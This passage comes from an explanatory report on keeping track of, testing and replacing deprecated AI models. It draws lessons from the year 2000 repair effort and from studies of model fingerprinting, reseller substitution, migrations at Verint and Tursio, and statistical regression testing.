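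Owners of local copies can put off replacing them, and may then forget to. Many customers of hosted models miss deadlines that the vendor emailed them, and owners of local copies get no such email. They can set a review date, but the model keeps running if everyone ignores it.

The AI Wire reports 151,448 models on Hugging Face that developers made from Alibaba's Qwen models, and 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen itself published 54 of those conversions. If Qwen corrected a flaw in one of its models, most people using a converted copy would need someone outside Qwen to convert the new version, and would then have to look for it.

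## Finding which models are in use

An owner has to know that an old model is in use before correcting or replacing it. Organisations fixing two-digit years in their programs before 2000 had the same difficulty, and many started without a complete list of those programs.

### The inventory of 1997

GAO put the inventory before any repair because agencies might not have the money, staff or time to fix everything and would have to choose. They also had to know which systems exchanged dates, because repairing one could break another. For each system, GAO asked agencies to record:

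- the business area or process it supported
- the platform, including the programming languages, database software and operating system
- the telecommunications it used
- its interfaces with other systems, inside and outside the agency
- its owners
- whether the source code and documentation were available and adequate

An agency without a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, could run the program but not easily change it. GAO told agencies to identify such systems as non-repairable. Every hosted AI model is non-repairable in this sense because only the vendor can change the weights.

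Many organisations could not have accounted properly for their source code. Thomas once spoke to 60 departmental IT directors from one of Britain's largest listed companies, and none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Typically, programmers had corrected and improved copies of the software in their own directories and documented nothing. They had since left, often for better pay, because experienced programmers were scarce in the late 1990s.

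An organisation can easily lose a prompt in the same way. Someone might improve its wording on a laptop, paste the result into a vendor's website and change jobs a year later.

### A sample record

Suppose the invented insurer also uses a model to draft replies to customers' emails. On 1 December 2026, its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafts replies to customers who ask what their policy covers; a staff member edits and sends each one |
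| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Exact version | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Access route | Direct requests to OpenAI from the insurer's mail server; the vendor's notices go to a mailbox that three people read |
| Where the version is named | The mail server's settings; a script that produces monthly reports |
| Prompt | Version 14, written in May 2026 and stored with the program's code |
| Other inputs | The customer's policy, today's date and a dated list of state rules |
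| Systems that use the output | The complaints log, which copies the topic label from each draft |
| Test evidence | September 2025: supervisors accepted 276 of 300 drafts (92%) about car and home policies |
| Not tested | Farm policies; emails in Spanish |
| Knowledge cutoff | June 2024 |
| Shutdown date | 14 January 2027; the vendor recommends gpt-6-luna |
| Review when | A state changes its rules; the insurer sells a new kind of policy; someone changes the prompt or version; staff rewrite more than 15% of drafts in a month; twelve months pass |

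The shutdown is just over six weeks away, and the test evidence has already expired. Someone rewrote the prompt eight months after the test, the twelve months ran out in September, and the insurer has had farm customers since June.

The insurer keeps its own copies of the prompt and test results because a vendor's storage can expire too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026 and has made its tool for running tests read-only.

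The shutdown date is the easiest field to keep current. A program can request OpenAI's list of models, which has an optional field for this date, so the insurer could compare the list with its records every night. The knowledge cutoff never changes for a given snapshot. A person has to fill in most of the other fields.

### Why models are hard to find

Since most developers in Kim's study wrote the model's name directly into their code, a text search for "gpt-" or "claude-" will find many uses. It will miss names that a program reads from a database and scripts on someone's laptop. The vendor's usage reports are a good second source because vendors charge by model, but the reports cover only the accounts that the organisation knows about. Downloaded models produce no bills, so finding them means searching disks for weight files.

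Aliases make it harder to count the models in use. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, surveyed the catalogue of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' servers, and found that the same weights routinely appeared as an alias, a dated snapshot, a free version and variants with different speeds or reasoning settings. An inventory that copies these names could list one model four times. It could also count an alias as one model after the vendor has replaced the weights behind it.

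For a model inside a purchased product, the buyer usually has to ask the supplier. In June 1998 the building company Bovis wrote to the owners of 870 buildings, warning them that the ventilation, heating or alarms might fail because of the date. Many of the owners probably hadn't realized that these systems used dates. Suppliers were not always honest. Thomas reports that some refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so that customers would buy a replacement.

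Unofficial use by staff leaves even less evidence. If an employee pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot on a personal account, the insurer's code and bills contain no sign of it. The insurer can ask staff, but they will answer truthfully only if they don't expect to be punished.

An organisation's record of the model it ordered may not match the model it receives. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries the developer doesn't serve. They found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at three of the services with LLMmap, a program that sends set questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised.

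Some of these mismatches look like fraud. Two services sold a model as "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Others may be version errors, since two resellers' "Gemini 2.0 Flash" resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even a model that matched its label could perform worse than it did through the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service.

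Ordinary hosting companies have a milder form of the problem. Bruckner cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. This can have innocent causes, such as quantisation (storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory).

### How well tests identify a model

Bruckner's own test relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Qwen3-Max always chose 42. Bruckner sent ten such requests in four languages to 165 models, up to 30 times each, for about $34 in total. For a typical request, two halves of one model's answers differed by 0.075 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), while answers from different models differed by 0.489.

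The test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of substitutes when its cut-off is set to make the two error rates equal. If the insurer checked 40 services and two of them secretly used another model, it would probably catch both, but it would also flag about three of the other 38. An alarm is therefore a reason to question the supplier, but it doesn't prove by itself that the model was switched.

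The test also has trouble when hosts legitimately serve the same model differently. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of companies serving the same model, and ten of these pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of unrelated model pairs did. The method doesn't work on models that always reason before answering, and someone has to renew the reference answers when a model changes. But it can reveal things a buyer might not think to ask about. For example, the test could not distinguish one company's flagship model, which the company markets as its own, from an open-weight Qwen model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result and doesn't accuse the company of deception.

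*KBF* (2026) reports a much better score for a method that compares a reseller with the official service. The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. But with only 16 checks, a method that wrongly flagged genuine models 10% of the time would still raise no false alarms nearly one time in five.

For an inventory of frozen versions, the most important mistake to catch is an older release of the right model, and this is also the hardest. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested for resellers that send only some requests to a substitute. Their method needs the weights of the advertised model, so it works only for open-weight models. For each reply it calculates

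score = (improbability of the reply − expected improbability) / standard deviation

where the improbability is measured under the advertised model. Honest hosts use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how varied a model's word choices are. The method therefore finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than about five to eight of them in 200.

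Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution 99% of the time in the median case. But when Qwen3.6-27B was served in place of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 69%, depending on the length of the replies and who hosted the old version.

Purchased products are harder to test because the manufacturer's own prompt changes how the model answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six services whose models they knew, it was right 96% of the time. In *AdaptPrint* (2026), LLMmap identified the right model only 36.6% of the time on simulated applications with 18 different prompts. Filters like those in many applications also rejected 133 of its 144 questions as off topic.

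*AdaptPrint* proposes identifying the model behind an application by asking the application questions that suit it, giving each candidate model the first half of a reply, and checking which model's continuation most resembles the second half. With three opening questions and 27 candidates, this method identified the right model 80.6% of the time. The real model was always among the candidates, which a buyer can't count on.

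A determined seller can probably defeat all these methods. Mei and colleagues cite work showing that a service can fake another model's fingerprint, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites evidence that fingerprinting misses quantised copies. The tests are good at catching crude substitutions by doubtful resellers. A reputable supplier's written answer is better evidence of which exact snapshot its product uses than any of these tests.

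### What official inventories record

American federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, gives the instructions for the latest round. Agencies must include pilots as well as finished systems, and AI built into other products. They may report common uses, such as summarising long reports, as a group. For other uses, OMB asks for the purpose, outputs, vendor and start date. For high-impact uses, meaning those with a large effect on people's rights or safety, it also asks whether the agency has tested the system and monitors it.

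OMB's federal inventory has no field for a model's version, its knowledge cutoff or the date its support ends. Unless agencies mentioned the version in a free-text answer, nobody could use the inventory to find out which agency systems will stop when GPT-4.1 shuts down in January.

The list has grown quickly, partly because agencies report more of what they already had. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses, 105% more than a year earlier. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a similar total but much less growth, so the two must have started from different figures for 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its reporting had changed and its use of AI had not changed in any major way. Many entries lack a category, and some agencies don't keep the identification numbers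 that let a reader follow a system from year to year.

Auditors have found gaps in the inventories for several years. After reviewing those for 2022, GAO told 15 agencies to add required information and correct their data. The Small Business Administration believed from 2021 to 2023 that it had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov. In 2024 it kept an internal list but didn't publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation, much the same reasons Thomas heard from the IT directors.

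The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general then found that the inventory omitted a pilot system meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

A complete inventory entry can still be uninformative. GAO found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* points out that the entries contain little information about how well the department's immigration tools perform.

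Banks have kept similar lists for longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models banks use for decisions such as lending. The regulators asked banks to record each model's purpose, the people responsible, the last update, past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid, which is an expiry date chosen by the bank.

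The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers have to enter the system's name, any other identifying reference, its purpose and whether it is still on the market. If an outside body has certified the system, they also enter the certificate's expiry date. These entries describe the whole product, and the model inside it could change without the product's name changing.

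Software suppliers can also give buyers a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI models.

| Inventory | Exact model version | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory, 2025 | No, only the vendor | No, only the start date |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Date of the last update | Period of expected validity |
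| EU database | Identifies the product | Only for a certificate, if there is one |
| SPDX 3.0 (2024) | Yes | Optional "valid until" date |
| CycloneDX 1.5 (2023) | Yes | No standard field |

None of the five has a dedicated field for the knowledge cutoff. The bills of materials come closest to what the insurer needs, because its software could read them and compare the model versions with vendors' shutdown dates. But they help only if suppliers provide them and fill in the optional fields.

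### Keeping the list current

Critics say that inventories are paperwork and go out of date once finished, which is largely true of a list that staff fill in once a year. Gemini 3.7 Flash was on sale for eight weeks, so a company could have adopted it and lost access to it between two annual surveys.

An organisation can avoid much of this by making its software depend on the list. The insurer could send all its requests to vendors through one internal server that refuses any model without an entry. A programmer who wants to use a new snapshot would have to add it to the list first, and the server's log would show when each model was last used. However, somebody has to run the server, and if it fails, every AI system stops.

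The server can't detect whether the named owner has left or whether the test still covers the work. If checking those fields takes 15 minutes per system, checking 40 systems takes ten hours each quarter. The insurer could save time by checking only the systems whose errors would cost customers money.

Thomas counts better inventories among the lasting benefits of the year 2000 work. He says most companies ended it with far more control over their equipment and a clearer picture of their suppliers. He sold year 2000 services, but the claim is plausible because companies had to ask their suppliers about every product they depended on. Buyers of AI products can write the same questions into their contracts, and require the supplier to name the exact model version and give notice before changing it.

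## Replacing a model without losing what worked

An organisation that finds an expired model in its inventory can add something around it, retrain it, replace it or stop using it. None of these corrects the model's past answers. After a programmer repaired PathLAN, for example, someone still had to contact the women who had received wrong results.

### What each option leaves unrepaired

| Option | What it can repair | What it leaves |
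|---|---|---|
| Add search, filters or instructions | Missing or outdated facts; errors that staff know about | The shutdown date; errors that nobody has noticed |
| Retrain | Outdated knowledge; a changed relation between input and answer | Anything missing from the new training data |
| Replace | A shutdown; often some outdated knowledge | Regressions; the new model's own knowledge cutoff |
| End the use | All further errors by the model | The work itself, which staff then have to do |

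The quickest fix is usually to add something around the model. The insurer, for example, can put the new write-off threshold in the prompt or use a filter to send farm claims to adjusters. But a filter catches only the cases someone has thought of, and instructions work less well as more are added. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) reports that models followed requirements less reliably as the number in a single prompt rose from 1 to 19, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%.

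Retraining is mainly an option for owners of downloaded weights, and it can make a model forget rare cases.

Ending a model's use removes its errors, but people have to do its work again. If the insurer switched off its claims assistant, adjusters would have to read 200 more claims a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 33 hours a day, or four full-time jobs.

Replacement keeps a hosted service running after a shutdown, so it is the usual choice. It also needs the most testing.

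### Why a model is harder to test than a date

Testers checking year 2000 repairs in 1999 knew what a correct program should output. For example, a warranty that runs from 1998 to 2001 lasts three years, and a correctly repaired program gives that result every time. Even so, GAO warned that testing could take more than half of an agency's year 2000 resources.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time because it normally chooses words partly at random. It may get a question right once and still get it wrong on four tries out of ten.

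A prompt written for one version of a model may not suit the next. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises customers not to treat that model as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and to start again from the shortest prompt that does the job. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. A program that expects a category could therefore receive a question. Kim found that some replacement models rejected a setting the old one had accepted, so changing the model name was not enough to restore the service. Only 8% of the changes in that study involved the prompt.

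Often nobody has written down what a correct answer is. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They left half of them out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement almost every time. A developer would have no reason to write down or test for such a requirement.

The researchers then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Nearly 6% of the unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy in an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o's answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A company that relied on either behavior would have lost it even though the model broke no rule in the company's prompt.

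### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

Verint, an American company that sells customer service software, had to make such a replacement in a large commercial service. The service answers questions from a company's own documents, mainly for call-centre staff who are helping a customer. It handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions and had been in use for over two years. Anthropic was about to retire the model behind it, Claude 3 Haiku. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe six steps:

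1. List the models that pass the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability.
2. Drop any that cannot reliably produce the required output format.
3. Count how often each model answers "I don't know", and compare its correctness with the old model's on each test set.
4. Drop models that decline noticeably more often, respond more slowly or answer less correctly.
5. Check the style of the remaining models' answers, and if necessary improve the prompt and test again.
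6. Choose one or more models that together cover every region and type of input, and decide between equals on price and quality.

Verint counted "I don't know" answers separately because it preferred them to confident wrong ones. Customers already accepted the old model's quality, which gave Verint a useful standard to test against.

Eleven models passed the first step. Both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models failed the second step because they did not reliably produce the XML format that Verint's software reads. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which the team fixed by adding examples to the prompt. The table shows the estimated change in the percentage of correct answers from Claude 3 Haiku to each of the others, on Verint's own customer-service questions and on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public set.

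| Model | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | Passed, but expensive and missing in some regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Dropped as too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as the main model |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Passed, but missing in some regions |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Passed, but expensive and missing in some regions |
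| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for requests that include files |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | Dropped: no clear improvement |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | Dropped: no clear improvement |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 | Dropped: worse |

Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku with Qwen3-32B, although Qwen3-32B was not the most accurate option. The new model was cheaper, responded in about half the time and was available in every region. It declined only 3% of Verint's own questions, compared with 12% for Claude 3 Haiku. Its weights are open, so Verint could keep running it if a hosting company withdrew it.

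The tests were small and only in English, although the service supports several languages. Casey and colleagues say Verint's own set had 51 questions, but the percentages they report fit a set of 94. A set of either size is too small to detect a fault that affects one customer in a hundred.

The team also tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite by rewriting it by hand in two ways, running it through Amazon's prompt-improvement tool, and using MIPROv2, which generates and compares prompts automatically. The Amazon tool's version did slightly better on Verint's questions and clearly worse on HotpotQA. One MIPROv2 prompt raised correctness on Verint's questions by 8 points, partly by declining 7.5% of them instead of 2.1%, but did not improve results on HotpotQA. Putting key instructions in capital letters seemed to help a little on both sets, but the gains were small enough to be due to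 chance. Verint's original prompt worked surprisingly well with the new models.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Checking every answer by hand would have taken too long, so Verint used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as an automatic grader. Three people first judged a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the team compared their judgments with the grader's. A grader's reliability can be described by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it passes.

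In the sample from Verint's own questions, people judged 40 answers right and 14 wrong. The best grader passed 37 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The researchers added one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each group, a standard adjustment for small samples, which gave a true positive rate of 38/42 = 0.905 and a false positive rate of 6/16 = 0.375.

A grader like this distorts the score. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the grader passes about 815 of the right answers and 37 of the wrong ones. The measured rate is then 85% and the true rate 90%. In general:

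measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the grader passes 85% of a new model's answers and 70% of the old one's. The true rates are (0.85 − 0.375) / 0.53, or about 90%, for the new model and (0.70 − 0.375) / 0.53, or about 61%, for the old one. The true gap is 28 points, nearly twice the measured 15.

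The sample has only 14 wrong answers, so the FPR is very uncertain. Casey and colleagues put it between 0.19 and 0.58 with 90% confidence. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Share the grader passed | True rate if FPR is 0.19 | True rate if FPR is 0.375 | True rate if FPR is 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| 70% | 71% | 61% | 37% |

The better model stays ahead in every column, but the estimate for the weaker one is almost useless.

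Casey and colleagues used a different calculation for their own comparison. It assumes that any answer has an even chance of being right before the grader sees it, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. The grader passed 82% of Qwen3-32B's answers to Verint's questions. Their method gives a true rate of 61% for the model, while the formula above gives 84%. Their method also shrinks the gaps between models, so Verint's gains were probably larger than the table of candidates shows.

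The correction needs a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. One standard measure that Verint tested passed 81% of the right answers and 81% of the wrong ones, so the correction would divide by roughly zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that results become unstable well before the denominator reaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that reported no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, and no formula can recover those defects from a count of zero.

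Reusing one pair of error rates for several models also assumes that the grader is equally likely to make each kind of mistake with every model. If the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, the grader may pass more of them, and the comparison will favour the new model unfairly. The safest check is to have people judge some answers from both models.

### 900 questions, 50 times each

Even a perfect grader would not show which cases had changed, because an overall score can rise while many individual answers get worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens when customers move to a newer model. In July and August 2026 they put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. Of the questions, 500 tested specialist knowledge, 100 tested hard mathematics, and 300 tested whether a model follows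 precise instructions.

| Test | Change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Questions reliably worse / better | Change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions reliably worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (500) | +2.3 points | 25 / 41 | +1.4 points | 22 / 38 |
| Mathematics (100) | +7.3 points | 6 / 17 | −4.1 points | 15 / 9 |
| Instructions (300) | +1.9 points | 25 / 34 | −3.9 points | 40 / 20 |

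In every comparison, some results improved and others got worse. A company that looked only at the 2.3-point rise on the knowledge test would have missed the 25 questions that GPT-5.5 answered less reliably than GPT-5.4.

The researchers used Fisher's exact test to define "reliably". For each question, they counted how often each version was right in its 50 attempts, then calculated the probability that two versions with the same underlying success rate would produce counts at least as far apart. That probability is about 0.1% for a drop from 45 right answers to 30, but about 40% for a drop from 35 to 30, which could easily be chance.

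Testing 500 questions at the usual 5% threshold could make up to 25 look changed even if none were. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%. It ranks the questions by p-value and sets a stricter threshold when fewer qualify. If 70 of the 500 qualify, the weakest needs a p-value of at most 70 × 0.05 / 500, or 0.7%. Xu and Wu also ignored changes smaller than 20 percentage points.

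As a final check, they pooled each question's 100 results, split them at random between two imaginary versions, and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these runs, the method flagged no questions, so the changes in the table are very unlikely to be noise.

Testing each question once would have missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions the researchers found across all the comparisons. With one randomly chosen attempt per version, only 87 showed up as a right answer turning wrong, while 105 showed no change and 10 looked like improvements. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar problem in small open-weight models, where a single attempt missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged a quarter of the unchanged questions.

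The effect of replacing a model also depends on how a company uses the answers. On the instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marker ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, while a program that needs an exact format would fail more often.

Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither trivial nor impossible for these models. Fewer answers would change on easy, routine work, so their percentages don't predict how many would change on an insurer's claims.

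### Two forced moves at Tursio

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, a company that lets business users search databases in ordinary language, has changed models several times. Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down in June 2025, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice for that model too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

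The company's old prompts passed all of its tests with GPT-4-32k, 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview and 98% with GPT-4.1. Each user question leads to 33 model requests on average, so if 2% of requests failed independently, about half of all questions would involve at least one failure. The test failures were probably more concentrated than that, so the real share may be much lower.

Some errors were easy to spot, such as GPT-4.5-preview adding messages that Tursio's software could not read. Others were silent, such as the newer models inventing column names and GPT-4.1 sometimes leaving out the sort order when a user asked for results "over time". A column called TIMES_LATE, which presumably counts late payments, was mistaken for a time.

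Tursio restored a 100% pass rate on GPT-4.1 by writing out what the old prompts had left implicit. Prompts of a few lines grew to about a page. For future migrations, the team compiled 110 questions from real customer use, at three levels of difficulty. Its first migration took a couple of months, and it says the new method takes a couple of weeks.

Rewriting prompts helped Tursio far more than Verint, probably because Tursio's old prompts relied on GPT-4-32k to infer what the developers meant, and GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally. Verint's prompt already stated its rules in detail. Tursio also revised its prompts until they passed the tests, so its 100% score is weaker evidence about new questions than a score on questions the team had set aside would be.

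If Tursio still uses GPT-4.1, it has to switch models again by 14 January 2027. The test questions will be more useful for that switch than the prompts, because the right answer to a question about late payments doesn't depend on the model.

### A minimum test set

These studies give a rough idea of how many cases a test needs. When an organisation runs two versions on the same cases, only the cases where one is right and the other wrong reveal a difference. In single attempts, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed in this way on 47 of the 500 knowledge questions, or 9.4%. A standard approximation is:

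cases needed = 8 × share of cases that differ / (smallest gap worth detecting)²

The factor of 8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A company would need 8 × 0.094 / 0.05², or about 300 cases, to detect a fall of 5 points, and about 840 to detect a fall of 3 points. With its 4,000 old claims, the insurer could detect a fall of about 1.4 points.

The insurer needs a separate set of claims for each kind of work it cares about, because its 4,000 car and home claims contain no information about barns. Around 300 farm claims that adjusters have decided would be a reasonable start. If the new model made no serious error on any of them, the insurer could be about 95% confident that its true rate of such errors was below 1%.

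Some cases, such as a suspected fraud that the old version caught, matter enough to test individually, and each needs many attempts. The table shows the smallest drop from a perfect record that Fisher's test would detect if the organisation tests a single case.

| Attempts per version | Right answers from the old version | Right answers from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 or fewer |
| 10 | 10 | 5 or fewer |
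| 50 | 50 | 44 or fewer |

Testing 50 critical cases 50 times on both versions takes 5,000 requests, which is cheap for a small model. People's time costs much more. The insurer's claims assistant needs no AI grader because it chooses one of three destinations, and a program can compare that choice with the adjuster's decision. Drafted emails have no single right answer, so the model that writes them needs an AI grader, and people have to measure that grader's error rates.

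Verint's 14 wrong answers were too few to estimate the FPR precisely. To estimate an FPR of about 0.375 to within 10 percentage points, at the same 90% confidence, a company needs about 63 wrong answers. If a quarter of all answers are wrong, as in Verint's sample, people would have to judge about 250 answers to find that many, or about 42 hours of work at ten minutes each. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose the sample so that the same amount of labelling gives a more precise result.

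The test should also cover behavior that the prompt doesn't specify. To find it, staff can look through old complaints and ask the people who use the output what they rely on. A program can easily check some of this behavior, such as the order of the fields or the length of a reply. If developers then adjust the prompt, they should use only half of the test cases to do so and save the rest for a final test.

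### Running both versions side by side

Old test cases cannot show how a model handles current work, so the organisation should also run the new version on live requests for a while. During this period, the organisation keeps using the old version's answers, and staff compare them with the new version's. OpenAI recommends a simple form of this, in which customers run typical requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch.

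If the two versions disagree on 6% of the insurer's 200 daily claims, adjusters have to read 12 a day, which takes two hours. After 20 working days the insurer would have compared the versions on 4,000 claims, which is plenty for common types. Rare types need longer. If 2% of claims come from farms, four arrive each day, and collecting 300 would take 75 working days.

Vendors' deadlines often don't allow that much time. Sixty days' notice is about 43 working days. If the insurer spends two weeks on tests and prompts, as Tursio did, it has 33 days left, enough for about 132 farm claims to arrive. Even if the new model handled all of them well, it could still make serious errors on up to about 2.3% of farm claims. The insurer could send farm claims to adjusters for a few months after the shutdown while it continued testing, or prepare its test set before any notice arrives.

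A model that takes actions is harder to run in parallel with its replacement. If two versions of a booking agent both handle a live request, the customer gets two tickets. The new version has to work on a copy of the company's records, which staff later compare with the live records.

### When the old model is safer

Newer models are often better. Six of Verint's candidate replacements answered more accurately than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. If Verint had been able to keep the old model, its customers would have received more wrong answers.

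Other comparisons have favoured the older model. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports results on 711 business tasks, such as handling airline requests, each run five times. The AI agent had to leave a database in exactly the right state. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests but scored about 4 points lower on these tasks. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7 to 9 points lower. On the tasks where results most clearly worsened, two thirds of the failures were either extra actions, such as a duplicate ticket, or wrong values written to a record. Toloka sells AI evaluation. It also tested the two generations months apart, so a hidden change on OpenAI's servers could explain part of the difference. But all 11 other upgrades within a model family raised the score on the same tasks, so the test does not simply favour old models.

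A customer who waits to upgrade may also be able to skip a bad version. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice, even though its overall score was higher. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss. A counselling service that stayed on GPT-4.1 until GPT-5.4 was available would have avoided the worst of the decline.

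Whether to upgrade also depends on how much harm each error does. On the knowledge test, GPT-5.5 improved 41 questions and worsened 25. If all the changes were the same size, the upgrade would be worthwhile unless a new error did more than about 1.6 times (41/25) as much harm as an old one it removed. In a trivia app, new and old errors do about equal harm. For the insurer, new errors may do more, because adjusters know the old model's typical mistakes and catch many of them, but would not expect the new ones.

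Keeping an old model makes the most sense when its task is stable, someone still measures its results, and nobody has yet built a test that could show a replacement is as good. It makes the least sense when facts the model learned have changed and no dated source corrects them, because the old version's errors are then certain and increasing, while the new version's regressions are only a risk.

The organisation also has to be able to keep the old model, which it can do if it has downloaded the weights. A customer of a hosted model can usually keep using it only until the shutdown date, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that. A company without such an arrangement can still limit the risk by moving its easiest work to the replacement first and having people handle the cases its tests did not cover.

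## Who pays for the repair

The organisation that uses a model normally pays for the time people spend testing its replacement, even when the vendor chose the deadline. Companies and governments argued over similar bills before 2000, when they repaired software that stored years as two digits.

### What the year 2000 repair cost

Nobody knows what the Y2K repair cost worldwide. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor. The table combines an estimate from John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, with others collected by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports Koskinen's figures.

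| Who made the estimate | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A *Newsweek* journalist | $500 billion | none given |
| International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm | $320 billion | $134 billion |
| Koskinen | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| US Commerce Department | none given | about $100 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | none given | $150 to $225 billion |

The Commerce Department's figure covers 1995 to 2001 and comes to about $365 per American, according to Nextgov (1999). The department thought spending had peaked in 1998 at about $32 billion. IDC's data, which Thomas quotes, show $34 billion for 1999, so the estimates differ on the peak year.

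The totals also mix repairs with ordinary spending. The department noted that some organisations had bought new software and hardware earlier than planned. A company that replaced its computers in 1999 instead of 2001 might count the whole price as a year 2000 cost, although it would soon have paid most of it anyway.

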